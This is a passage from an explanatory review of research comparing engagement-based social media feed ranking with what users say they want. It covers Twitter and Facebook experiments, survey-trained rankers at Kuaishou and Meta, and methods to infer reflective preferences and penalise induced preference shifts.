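| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Users slightly preferred the engagement feed over all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations, equivalent to engagement ranking adding about one unwanted tweet for every seventeen political tweets it showed. This is a modest failure, and users still wanted more than half of the political tweets it chose.

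Across all tweets, users barely preferred those in the engagement feed to those in the chronological one, even though Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, users should have clearly preferred the engagement feed's tweets.

It is less clear why users disliked the political tweets. Anger and hostility are the obvious explanation, but the two feeds also differed in other ways. Right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets that left-leaning users saw in the chronological feed and 16% in the engagement feed, so some of these users may have been objecting to the opinions rather than the hostility. The engagement feeds also contained far fewer tweets from big news outlets. The New York Times had 529 tweets in the chronological feeds and 135 in the engagement feeds, and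 Reuters had 532 and 14, so some users may have preferred plain news to argument.

Elon Musk's tweets took up about 8% of the places in the engagement feeds. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had special code to boost them, which Musk denied. Milli and colleagues thought the amplification looked abnormally high. The Twitter feed they audited that February may therefore not have been ranked purely by engagement.

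Participants were also younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% of them leaned left. They answered right after reading each tweet, in a survey that covered some twenty tweets in about half an hour, so their answers are fairly quick stated preferences. A user who says they don't want to see a distressing report may decide the next day that it was worth reading.

### What happened when the answers did the ranking

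Milli and colleagues then used these answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

The feed ranked by what users said they wanted was less partisan almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Ranking this way could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

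By contrast, earlier research on Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan found that engagement ranking increased people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different because people endorse it on reflection. Someone who is embarrassed to learn that they click more on posts by people of their own race might see nothing wrong with preferring posts by their own party.

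The random tie-breaking mattered a lot. On average, about two tweets appeared in both feeds, leaving about eighteen different tweets per user, of which the average user wanted about eleven. For that user, wanted tweets would fill all ten places, and one would be dropped at random. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This version satisfied stated preferences just as well, since it changed only the order of tweets with equal scores. It greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share from the reader's own side. A platform choosing among thousands of posts would have far more ties to break, so it might be able to reduce hostility without showing people anything they want less.

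This re-ranking was exploratory. The researchers had not committed to the analysis in advance, and nobody used the resulting feed. Engagement ranking had also picked about half of the tweets in the pool, so the pool may have held very few civil tweets from the other side, which users might have welcomed. A real platform would also have to predict users' answers instead of collecting them for every post.

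### Values in the abstract

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed on the same platform, by then called X, with what people say matters to them in life. The study recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. A language model rated how strongly posts expressed each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the security of society. Using only posts from accounts each person followed, the researchers measured which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This avoids one problem with the Twitter audit, where the engagement feed could include posts from accounts the user did not follow.

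They then compared each person's own ranking of the values with the ranking in their feed, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, at 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified were slightly negatively correlated with people's own, at −0.15. The mismatch was clear for Democrats, at −0.23, but the correlation for Republicans was close to zero, at −0.04. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

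Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats ran slightly against their values, presumably because people often reply to disagree. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who reply to posts they disagree with could be shown more of them. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The analysis of people's own behaviour covered 961 actions by 149 participants, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies.

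People's general values also only loosely predict what they want to read. Somebody who ranks caring far above tradition may still want to know about a dispute in the local church, and may find posts about kindness dull. A correlation of −0.15 shows that X's feed emphasised different things from the ones people value most, but not that they disliked the posts.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) also compares what people say they want with what they engage with. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to what they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable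 ones, but while scrolling they had engaged with both about equally.

Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone had engaged with a kind of low-quality post and then gave that kind one coin or none. Of the 38 people who reached that stage, 34 showed a gap. But an even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin is not clear evidence of rejection. The researchers excluded the four people without a gap because they wanted to learn how people explain the difference. Their study cannot show how common the gap is among young adults.

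In interviews, the remaining 20 participants each arranged some of 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as an undecided 18-year-old, and then compared it with the same posts ranked by total engagement. Most put accuracy and a balance of viewpoints ahead of entertainment. One placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. On average, the participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did.

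Most participants blamed platforms for chasing engagement, and one called the engagement feed a "war zone". But two deliberately built feeds much like it, reasoning that a company wants people to stay, and two others did so by accident because they could not tell which sources were reliable.

Their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, so Kim and colleagues suggested that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. The Twitter audit gives reason to doubt this, because its participants disproportionately rejected the other side's tweets when they judged real tweets for their own feeds. People probably find it easier to want balance in somebody else's feed than in their own. The two results also suggest that a platform could get quite different feeds by asking users "What should a good feed contain?" than by asking "Do you want more posts like this one?",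 although both questions ask for stated preferences.

### Clicking on what one would rather not read

The evidence so far compares what people chose with what they said. Another approach is to remove a type of post and see what happens. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) did this with a browser extension that 742 people installed on their computers. A classifier estimated what share of readers would find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make somebody leave a discussion. After two weeks of only recording, the extension spent six weeks hiding Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts and comments that scored above 0.3. It did this for a random group of users, without telling them.

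The extension hid about 7% of what these users would have seen and cut the average toxicity score by 73%. Users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (a 9% drop) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (a 7% drop). The researchers found no clear change in time on Twitter. Users also saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook, and their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

Hiding toxic posts reduced clicks to open a comment section by 24% on Facebook and 13% on Twitter, but had little consistent effect on the total of likes, posts and reposts, which other people can see. Toxic posts seem to attract people who want to look without appearing to approve, and a ranking score that rewards private clicks will tend to favour such posts.

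None of this shows that people were better off without the posts. Users spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other social sites such as Reddit, which offset most of the time they no longer spent on the three platforms. They may have gone there because the filtered sites had become duller. A survey at the end found no significant differences in well-being or in how much people valued having the extension for another month. But only just over half of the participants answered, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

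*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) describes how harmful content can make people want to spend more time on a platform. Someone may dislike seeing an insulting post but still be unable to resist reading the replies. More such posts would then raise that person's engagement and lower their welfare.

To test whether this happens, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans. They told participants that they were hiring someone to transcribe 100 social media posts, and had everyone practise on two. The second post was randomly chosen to be a statement of hatred for Black people, the same sentence about hating Mondays, an obscene insult, or "You are very misguided". A link below the post led to its comments, which participants could open but didn't need to.

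Overall, 34% opened the comments. The toxic versions raised the rate by 6.1 percentage points, or 18%. Most of the effect came from the hateful post, which raised the rate by 9.4 points. The obscene post raised it by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers measured welfare by asking how much money people would need to transcribe the 100 posts. The lowest bidder would get the job and be paid the second-lowest bid, which gave people a reason to name the smallest sum they would accept. If people clicked because they enjoyed toxic posts, they should have asked for less after seeing one. Instead, people who had seen the hateful post asked for 62 cents more, on an average of $13.61, and the obscene post made a difference of only 3 cents. Participants found the hateful post less entertaining than its harmless version, but the obscene post more entertaining than its polite version.

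The 62-cent difference is weak evidence. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded pilot participants or counted only people who had passed every comprehension check. It also measures how people felt about a paid chore after seeing a single example, which is quite different from scrolling through a feed. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they kept the result on curiosity and engagement in the abstract but left out the one on welfare. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that extra clicks mean extra enjoyment, but much weaker reason to think they mean harm.

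### Time the log counts as interest

Content can disappoint people without being toxic. A person opens a video that looks promising, watches for a while, realises it is not what they wanted and leaves. The platform records a click and some watch time. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call the uncertainty before a decision "hesitation". They use "tolerance" for carrying on with something unwanted after hesitating, before losing interest.

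Two online surveys drew 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation at some point. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they spent a long time on something and then found it uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform if this kept happening.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The first includes anyone who has ever been unsure about a recommendation, and the last is a prediction about a hypothetical situation. The researchers recruited through a Chinese community for software developers, so the respondents were not typical users. The surveys show that the experience is familiar, but not how much time it takes up each day.

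The behavioural part of the work is more useful to a platform. Zou and colleagues treat two patterns as signs of tolerance: clicking on a product without saving or buying it, and watching much less of a video than the user normally does. In an A/B test on a large video platform, they stopped treating such behaviour as ordinary interest, and the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. This suggests the patterns carry information that a click alone does not. But returning the next day is still engagement, and someone who abandons a video after ten seconds may be glad to have ruled it out quickly.

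### Hours people would rather not spend

Some people may like each item well enough and still wish they had stopped earlier. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure this in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 Americans who installed an app that tracked their phone use. At the start, participants averaged about two and a half hours a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers let a random group set daily limits for themselves, starting the next day. These participants set limits and cut their use by about 22 minutes a day. People with no self-control problem would have no reason to restrict their future choices this way.

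Allcott and colleagues paid another group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, and it stayed lower for weeks after they ended, which suggests it had been partly a habit. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The 31% figure is the best-known estimate of the gap, but it comes from the model and not directly from behaviour. The limits people set for themselves reduced their use by about 14%. The model's estimate is higher partly because people do not fully foresee their lapses, and partly because each lapse strengthens the habit. The experiment also provides little evidence about ranking, because it did not vary what any feed showed, and people can overuse a chronological feed or a web browser too.

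Deactivation trials go further by removing the whole service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020) paid a random group of American users to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, which freed about an hour a day. The users' reported well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about current news. Weeks after the trial ended, they still used Facebook over a fifth less than the control group.

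A larger trial before the 2020 election found smaller gains. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved more in the six-week group than in the one-week group, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

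The amount people want in return for giving up Facebook, however, suggests that they value it. In the 2018 trial, the typical user wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks, a large sum given that it was making them slightly less happy. Allcott and colleagues found that those who had left valued Facebook somewhat less afterwards, as one would expect if they had been overrating it out of habit. But Mosquera and colleagues (2020), who kept students off Facebook for a week in *The Economic Effects of Facebook*, found that the students valued it more afterwards, even though they reported being less depressed. The students may have missed information they needed, or a week may have been long enough to produce a craving but too short to break a habit.

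People who demand a high price to deactivate Facebook aren't necessarily making a mistake, either. Some use it to hear about a cousin's wedding or arrange a football match, and they may reasonably want those things even if they don't improve their average mood. Deactivation removes all of this along with the ranked feed, so a gain of 0.06 standard deviations could be the net result of a larger benefit from escaping the ranking and a loss from missing friends. The gain could also have little to do with the ranking.

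## How can a platform learn what users would endorse on reflection?

The simplest way is to ask users. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram show small samples of people short questions about individual posts or videos, then train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. But few people reply, and those who do usually answer within seconds of watching. Some researchers have therefore tried to infer what users value from their behaviour, either by starting from one button with a clear meaning or by studying when people return to the platform.

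### From a few answers to a ranking

A platform starts by asking users a question, such as "Was this video worth your time?", after a small random share of views. On most platforms, a minority of users produce most of the likes and comments, so a ranker trained on engagement learns mostly from them. Sampling views at random also reaches people who watch but never like or comment.

Engineers then train a model on the answers to predict how likely a given user is to say yes about a given item. Its inputs are much the same as for predicting a like: the user's history, the item's content and other people's reactions to it. The model can make this prediction for every candidate item, including the vast majority that nobody will ever answer a question about.

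These estimates are rough. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues reported, one platform put the typical correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers at around 0.2. The predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers, so they will often be wrong about a particular video, but they can still help the platform choose among many. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, picking the tenth of videos with the highest predictions raises the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations.

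The platform adds the prediction to the ranking score with some weight, as in the earlier example of the quarrel and the practical guide, and runs an A/B test. It can fairly easily compare the two groups' answers about individual items. Broader questions are much harder to use, because most ranking changes affect people's overall satisfaction with a platform too little to detect. After Facebook redesigned its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%.

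### Questionnaires in short-video feeds

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, which the Chinese company Kuaishou uses to train its short-video ranking on questionnaire answers. After at least seven seconds, or half of the video, a viewer may see the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" at the bottom of the screen. The viewer can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain" with one tap. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, so the company receives at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

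The model would learn almost nothing from these answers if engineers mixed them with the behavioural data, so EASQ keeps the two separate. The main part of the ranker learns from behaviour, and a small add-on learns from the questionnaire answers. The add-on is built with LoRA, a technique that attaches relatively few adjustable numbers to an existing model. It is trained on pairs of videos with different answers to score the more satisfying one higher. The main part can use the add-on's output, but training on behaviour cannot overwrite the add-on.

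A further training step pushes the main part to favour the satisfying video in each pair. The push is stronger when the main part separates the two videos less clearly than the add-on does. This step adapts direct preference optimisation, a method developed for training chatbots on human comparisons. Only the main part ranks videos for users, so EASQ changes the scoring model instead of adding a survey term to the score.

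Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two settings, against the ranking that Kuaishou was already using:

| Measure | Change in setting 1 | Change in setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The changes are small, as is usual for a ranking that has been tuned for years, and they all go in the direction the company wanted. They are weaker evidence about what users would endorse, because the test measured satisfaction with the same questionnaire that had trained the system. The question also appears while the video is playing, so it records how people feel at that moment. Somebody watching a fortieth clip at one in the morning may well tap "Satisfied" even if they would regret it later. Li and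 colleagues validated the questionnaire by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual. That rules out random tapping, but it is an odd test for a questionnaire meant to correct the engagement signals used in ranking.

Behavioural signals also contradict one another. A model may predict that someone will watch a video to the end but not like it, and the reverse for the next one. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, a second study from Kuaishou, call the resulting error "satisfaction label bias". It arises when the average of the behavioural predictions puts two videos in a different order from the one the user's real satisfaction would give. Their system estimates a satisfaction score μ and an uncertainty σ² for each video, and then calculates:

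P(A should rank above B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If A leads by 1 point and each video has an uncertainty of 0.5, the probability is 84%. If each has an uncertainty of 2, it falls to 69%. Training raises the uncertainty of videos whose behavioural predictions conflict, and gives pairs containing such videos more weight. Otherwise the model would learn mostly from the easy pairs, on which every signal agrees.

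Shao and colleagues used questionnaire answers to check whether uncertainty identifies the videos whose order based on behaviour differs from the order implied by the questionnaires. Across 3 million samples, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the two orders. When they added the method to EASQ and tested it on past questionnaires, the hit rate for the top-ranked video rose from 48% to 53%.

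This is a useful way to find where behaviour misleads, but the extra weight adds no information about which order is correct, because the labels for those pairs still come from behaviour. In a seven-day A/B test against EASQ, likes rose by 1.3% and long views by 1.1%. Shao and colleagues count both among their "user satisfaction metrics" but give no questionnaire results from the test.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, asked users of a video feed in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". It asked separate samples whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests. Each question drew about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. Answers about returning predicted whether people came back the next day better than answers to the other two questions or engagement signals did, especially for people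 with little history on the platform. When Meta added a model that predicts these answers to its ranking, retention, engagement and content quality improved in a 14-day A/B test.

Average answers to Meta's return question correlated at 0.63 with average answers to "worth your time", so the two overlap only in part. A person trying to give up a nightly habit could honestly answer "very likely" to the return question and "not at all" to "worth your time". The return question is probably better for predicting retention but worse for finding out what users endorse.

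### Which signals predict that people will stay?

Platforms judge most signals by how well they predict retention, meaning whether people keep choosing to open the app. Participants in a workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues agreed that engagement involving more time, effort or intention tends to predict retention best. A long comment is a stronger signal than a short one, and a repost with added text is stronger than a bare repost. Bookmarking an item and following its author are also strong signals. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

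Scoring items for quality can also help, although the benefit may take months to appear. In one test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, YouTube gave lower scores to videos that looked trashy or read like a tabloid. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had overtaken a comparison group's. Facebook ran roughly the opposite experiment by removing some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking used for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. An ordinary test of one or two weeks would have favoured the wrong ranking in both cases, which is a reason for caution about the week-long results from Kuaishou.

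Several platforms said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other survey models did not, and the result depended on how the question was worded and how retention was defined. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this point. Kuaishou and Meta have since published some, but it covers only days or weeks.

Surveys can also reduce how much misinformation users see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content using predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

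Companies do not always choose their questions neutrally. Several platforms have tested different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Users answer such a question sincerely, but the company already knows roughly which posts their answers will push down.

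### One button with a clear meaning

Users sometimes tell a platform what they want without being asked, by muting a topic or pressing "not interested". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends treating the use of such controls and settings as the most robust evidence of what users value over the long term, when a platform has enough of this data. Most platforms don't, because at most a few percent of users on a typical platform use any control other than following accounts. One company raised participation as much as tenfold by prompting people and making the buttons easier to find.

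Even rare signals can be valuable when a model generalises from them. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict when users would press the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions to rank posts. Answers to the "worth your time" question improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a way to use one such button to work out what all other kinds of behaviour indicate about value. They treat whether a user values an item as a yes-or-no fact that can't be observed directly, and look for an "anchor", an action that establishes the answer when it occurs. For Twitter's notifications they chose "See less often", and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

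These invented numbers illustrate the method. Suppose 10,000 people click on a notification about a tweet, 2,000 of them do not value the tweet, and 100 of those 2,000 press "See less often". Each press then represents 20 people who did not value the tweet. If 300 of the 10,000 also retweet and one of them presses the button, that implies about 20 of the retweeters did not value the tweet and 280, or 93%, did. If 4,000 linger for more than six seconds and 40 of them press the button, that implies about 800 did not value the tweet and 3,200, or 80%, did. Retweeting is therefore stronger evidence of value than lingering.

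Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. They started from a 50% chance that a user values a notification. A click raised the estimate to 65%, watching a video to 77%, replying to 93%, and retweeting, quoting or favouriting to about 95% or higher. The model also captured combinations of behaviour that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was good evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there, but not if the user was already in the app.

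The researchers arrived at this model after two others failed. One treated actions as independent evidence and gave almost all of them a value of zero. The other allowed for the order in which actions must happen, but still treated most engagement as a bad sign. People tend to open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, so those who have clicked are more likely to press the button. The model gave sensible results once it included this link between clicking and pressing the button.

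"Sensible" here means that the results matched what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest comparing the results with users' survey answers, but did not do so. Their starting figures were also rough. To estimate how many clicks came from people who did not value the notification, they compared notifications sent at random with notifications the algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of those the algorithm chose.

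The 93% for replies is especially doubtful because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people may reply out of anger. The method can allow for this only if angry repliers press "See less often" as readily as other dissatisfied people do. If they would rather argue than see fewer such tweets, the method will treat their replies as a sign that they value the tweets. A positive anchor would have problems too, since Twitter users pressed "favourite" to bookmark a tweet or politely end a conversation, as well as to show that they liked something.

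### Inferring value from when people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which session length doesn't show whether users stayed on impulse or because they valued the content. They propose looking at the time between sessions instead. They reason that a session that appeals to impulse may bring someone back within the hour but soon stops affecting whether they return, whereas a worthwhile session makes a return more likely for much longer.

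They express this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. A user's rate of visits at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − tₖ)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − tₖ))]

The sum runs over all earlier visits, and tₖ is the time of each one. The other terms are:

- μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway.
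- α₁ is the expected number of further visits that a session triggers directly through momentary pull, and α₂ is the number it triggers through lasting value. Both depend on how well the session's content matched the user's impulsive and considered tastes.
- β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade. The model assumes that β₁ is larger, so that pull fades faster.

Suppose a session has α₁ = α₂ = 0.4, with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Pull and value will each trigger 0.4 further visits on average, but the visits from pull tend to come sooner. Immediately after the session, pull adds 1.6 to the visit rate and value adds 0.4. One unit of time later, pull adds 0.03 and value adds 0.15. A platform with enough visits can use this difference in timing to infer which content produces which effect, and then rank by users' considered tastes alone.

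Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible under certain conditions. The two effects must fade at different rates, and the user must have seen a wide enough variety of content. What the platform shows in a session also must not depend on when the user visited before. Real recommenders constantly learn from past visits, so they probably violate this condition.

The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the model itself. Ranking by the estimated considered tastes achieved the highest value possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of both kinds of taste, which stood in for engagement, lost almost half of that value even when the two kinds conflicted only slightly. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could not distinguish them.

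A platform may need a great deal of data to learn what a user would endorse. To study the effect of the fading rates, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions each, all for one simulated user. Somebody who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions, so a platform would have to pool data from similar people, as the researchers suggest.

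The most doubtful assumption is that only valuable sessions have lasting effects. Habits can last too, as the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggested, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. A session can also be valuable without leading to return visits. For example, a clear video on mending a tap may be very useful but give its viewer no reason to come back until the next leak.

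Pinterest uses a simpler version of the idea in a live product. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes how the company links the items people save to their later visits, and ranks items higher if saving them tends to bring people back. Returning to a saved recipe is a more deliberate act than watching the next clip. In an online experiment with 24 million users, the change raised the number of active users by 0.1%. But Pinterest designed the system to increase retention, and the result does not show whether the people who returned were glad they had.

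### How far can the answers be trusted?

If fewer than one view in 10,000 gets a survey answer, the people who answer are unlikely to be typical. Suppose a platform surveys equal numbers of heavy and light users, and 80% of the heavy users are satisfied but only 50% of the light users are. If 4% of the heavy users answer and 1% of the light users do, 74% of the answers will be positive, although only 65% of the users surveyed are satisfied.

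The usual remedy is to estimate how likely each kind of user is to answer and give more weight to answers from those who seldom do. In this example, counting each light user's answer four times gives exactly 65%. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their answers by age, region, activity and time on the platform. They also asked about videos people had skipped, because a survey that appears only after somebody has watched for a while will miss the worst recommendations. Weighting cannot correct for differences the platform does not record. If people answer mainly when a video has annoyed them, those who answer will differ even from other users of the same age and habits.

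Small research projects find it harder to get enough survey answers. POPROX is a news recommender that academics run for experiments. According to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025), its team keeps surveys short by measuring each quality with a single question, and is considering rewarding people for responding. Large platforms can collect more answers where their predictions are worst. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model's performance varied between subjects such as cats and politics.

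Choosing when to survey people is harder, because they need time to reflect but may forget what they watched. Meta asked its questions immediately after each video and showed a thumbnail that people could replay, so they didn't have to rely much on memory, but they also had little time to reflect. A survey the next morning would allow more reflection, but few people can remember one particular clip out of forty.

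Some platforms compromise by asking about a whole session when the user next opens the app. This can also pick up regret about the session's length, which questions about single items miss. But it leaves out anyone so dissatisfied that they never came back.

Respondents may also say what sounds respectable, or be polite. Participants in the workshop found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and in practice it doesn't separate fairly good items from excellent ones. YouTube responded with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of "good" in between.

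Another remedy is to ask indirectly. People answer "Do you think this post would make people angry?" noticeably differently from "Does this post make you angry?", and they may find it easier to answer the indirect version honestly. But the indirect version is not about the user's own experience, and the study by Kim and colleagues suggested that people may judge differently for others than for themselves.

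Once a survey affects ranking, some people will try to manipulate it. Users already do this with the controls for reporting and dismissing posts. A 2019 study of Twitter found people using them to benefit their own account or a favoured cause. Platforms respond by capping the effect of any one person's reports and scoring how trustworthy each user's reports have been. A random survey is harder to abuse this way because nobody can choose to receive it.

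Creators could still learn which features raise predicted satisfaction and imitate them, just as they learned to write headlines that attract clicks. The model is the weak point because it has to predict users' answers for nearly every view. A platform can guard against this by continuing to collect fresh answers and by evaluating its ranking with a question it did not use in training. It could then easily spot a feed that raised "Satisfied" answers but not next-morning approval.

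### When the ranking changes the user

A recommender that earns a reward for every "Satisfied" answer can do well by finding videos that suit the user or, over a longer period, by shifting the user's tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply. This can happen without any engineer intending it. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, so it will strengthen any sequence of recommendations that leads to higher rewards later, including one that changes the user's tastes.

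Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this problem with engagement as the reward in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Some tastes produce more engagement than others, perhaps because more content exists to satisfy them or because people who hold them are more predictable. The same argument applies to satisfaction, since satisfied users give high ratings on a questionnaire however their tastes came about. Systems that look only one step ahead have no incentive to change people, but they can still do so by accident.

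Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms estimate such changes before launching a new ranking. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer each user's current tastes and predict how they will develop.
2. Simulate what the new ranking would show these users, what they would choose and how their tastes would change in response.
3. Compare the simulated tastes with a "safe" benchmark, and penalise the ranking for recommendations that only the changed user would like.

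They use two benchmarks. One is the user's initial tastes. The other is the tastes that the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stands in for how people change when no algorithm is steering them. The penalised system then maximises:

value to current tastes + ν₁ × value to initial tastes + ν₂ × value to tastes under random recommendations

ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two safeguards. A video now earns a high total only if it would also appeal to the person the user used to be, and to the person they would otherwise have become.

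The researchers tested this on simulated users, with equal weight on all three terms. The figures are total values over a series of ten recommendations:

| Ranking system | Value to current tastes | Value to initial tastes | Value to tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

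Without the penalty, the long-term system produced the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes they had not held before. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also lowered engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would consider that a small drop, although Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as slightly lower. These systems trained on the simulated users' true behaviour. When the researchers instead used their estimated model of users, as a real platform would have to, the penalty worked nearly as well.

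Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation to reward shifting users' tastes, and its users drift towards whatever tastes are most convenient. It therefore doesn't show that any platform shifts tastes in this way, and they note that nobody has measured how much this happens in practice.

Their benchmarks are also debatable. Random recommendations favour whatever the platform has most of, so they are not neutral. If somebody comes to love opera through a feed, the penalty would count against the feed, because their tastes have moved away from their initial ones. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes, but defend it as a cautious rule for cases where nobody knows which changes are good.

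The "preferences" in their model are also only whatever best explains a user's immediate choices. To protect reflective preferences, a platform would need to run the same comparison on survey answers, asking whether the person who joined a year ago would have endorsed what the feed shows now. It could show new users a long-standing user's feed and ask whether they endorse it, but they would be judging whether it suits them, and might not see what the other person had learned to enjoy over a year of watching.

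## What happens when users tell the feed in words what they want?

Users get somewhat more of what they ask for. When Meta let people give specific reasons for disliking a post and then used those reasons to rank posts, dislikes fell by 2.7%. But most users never make a request, and researchers have mostly measured whether a feed follows requests. They know much less about whether people are better off when it does.

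The feedback buttons on most platforms carry little information. Someone who presses "not interested" under a video of a shouting match may object to the topic, the creator or the shouting. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a sentence such as "more local history, but nothing sensational" and judge whether a post fits it.

### From a sentence to a ranking

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, describe a tool that builds feeds from written intentions. It runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own feeds. Bonsai works in four steps:

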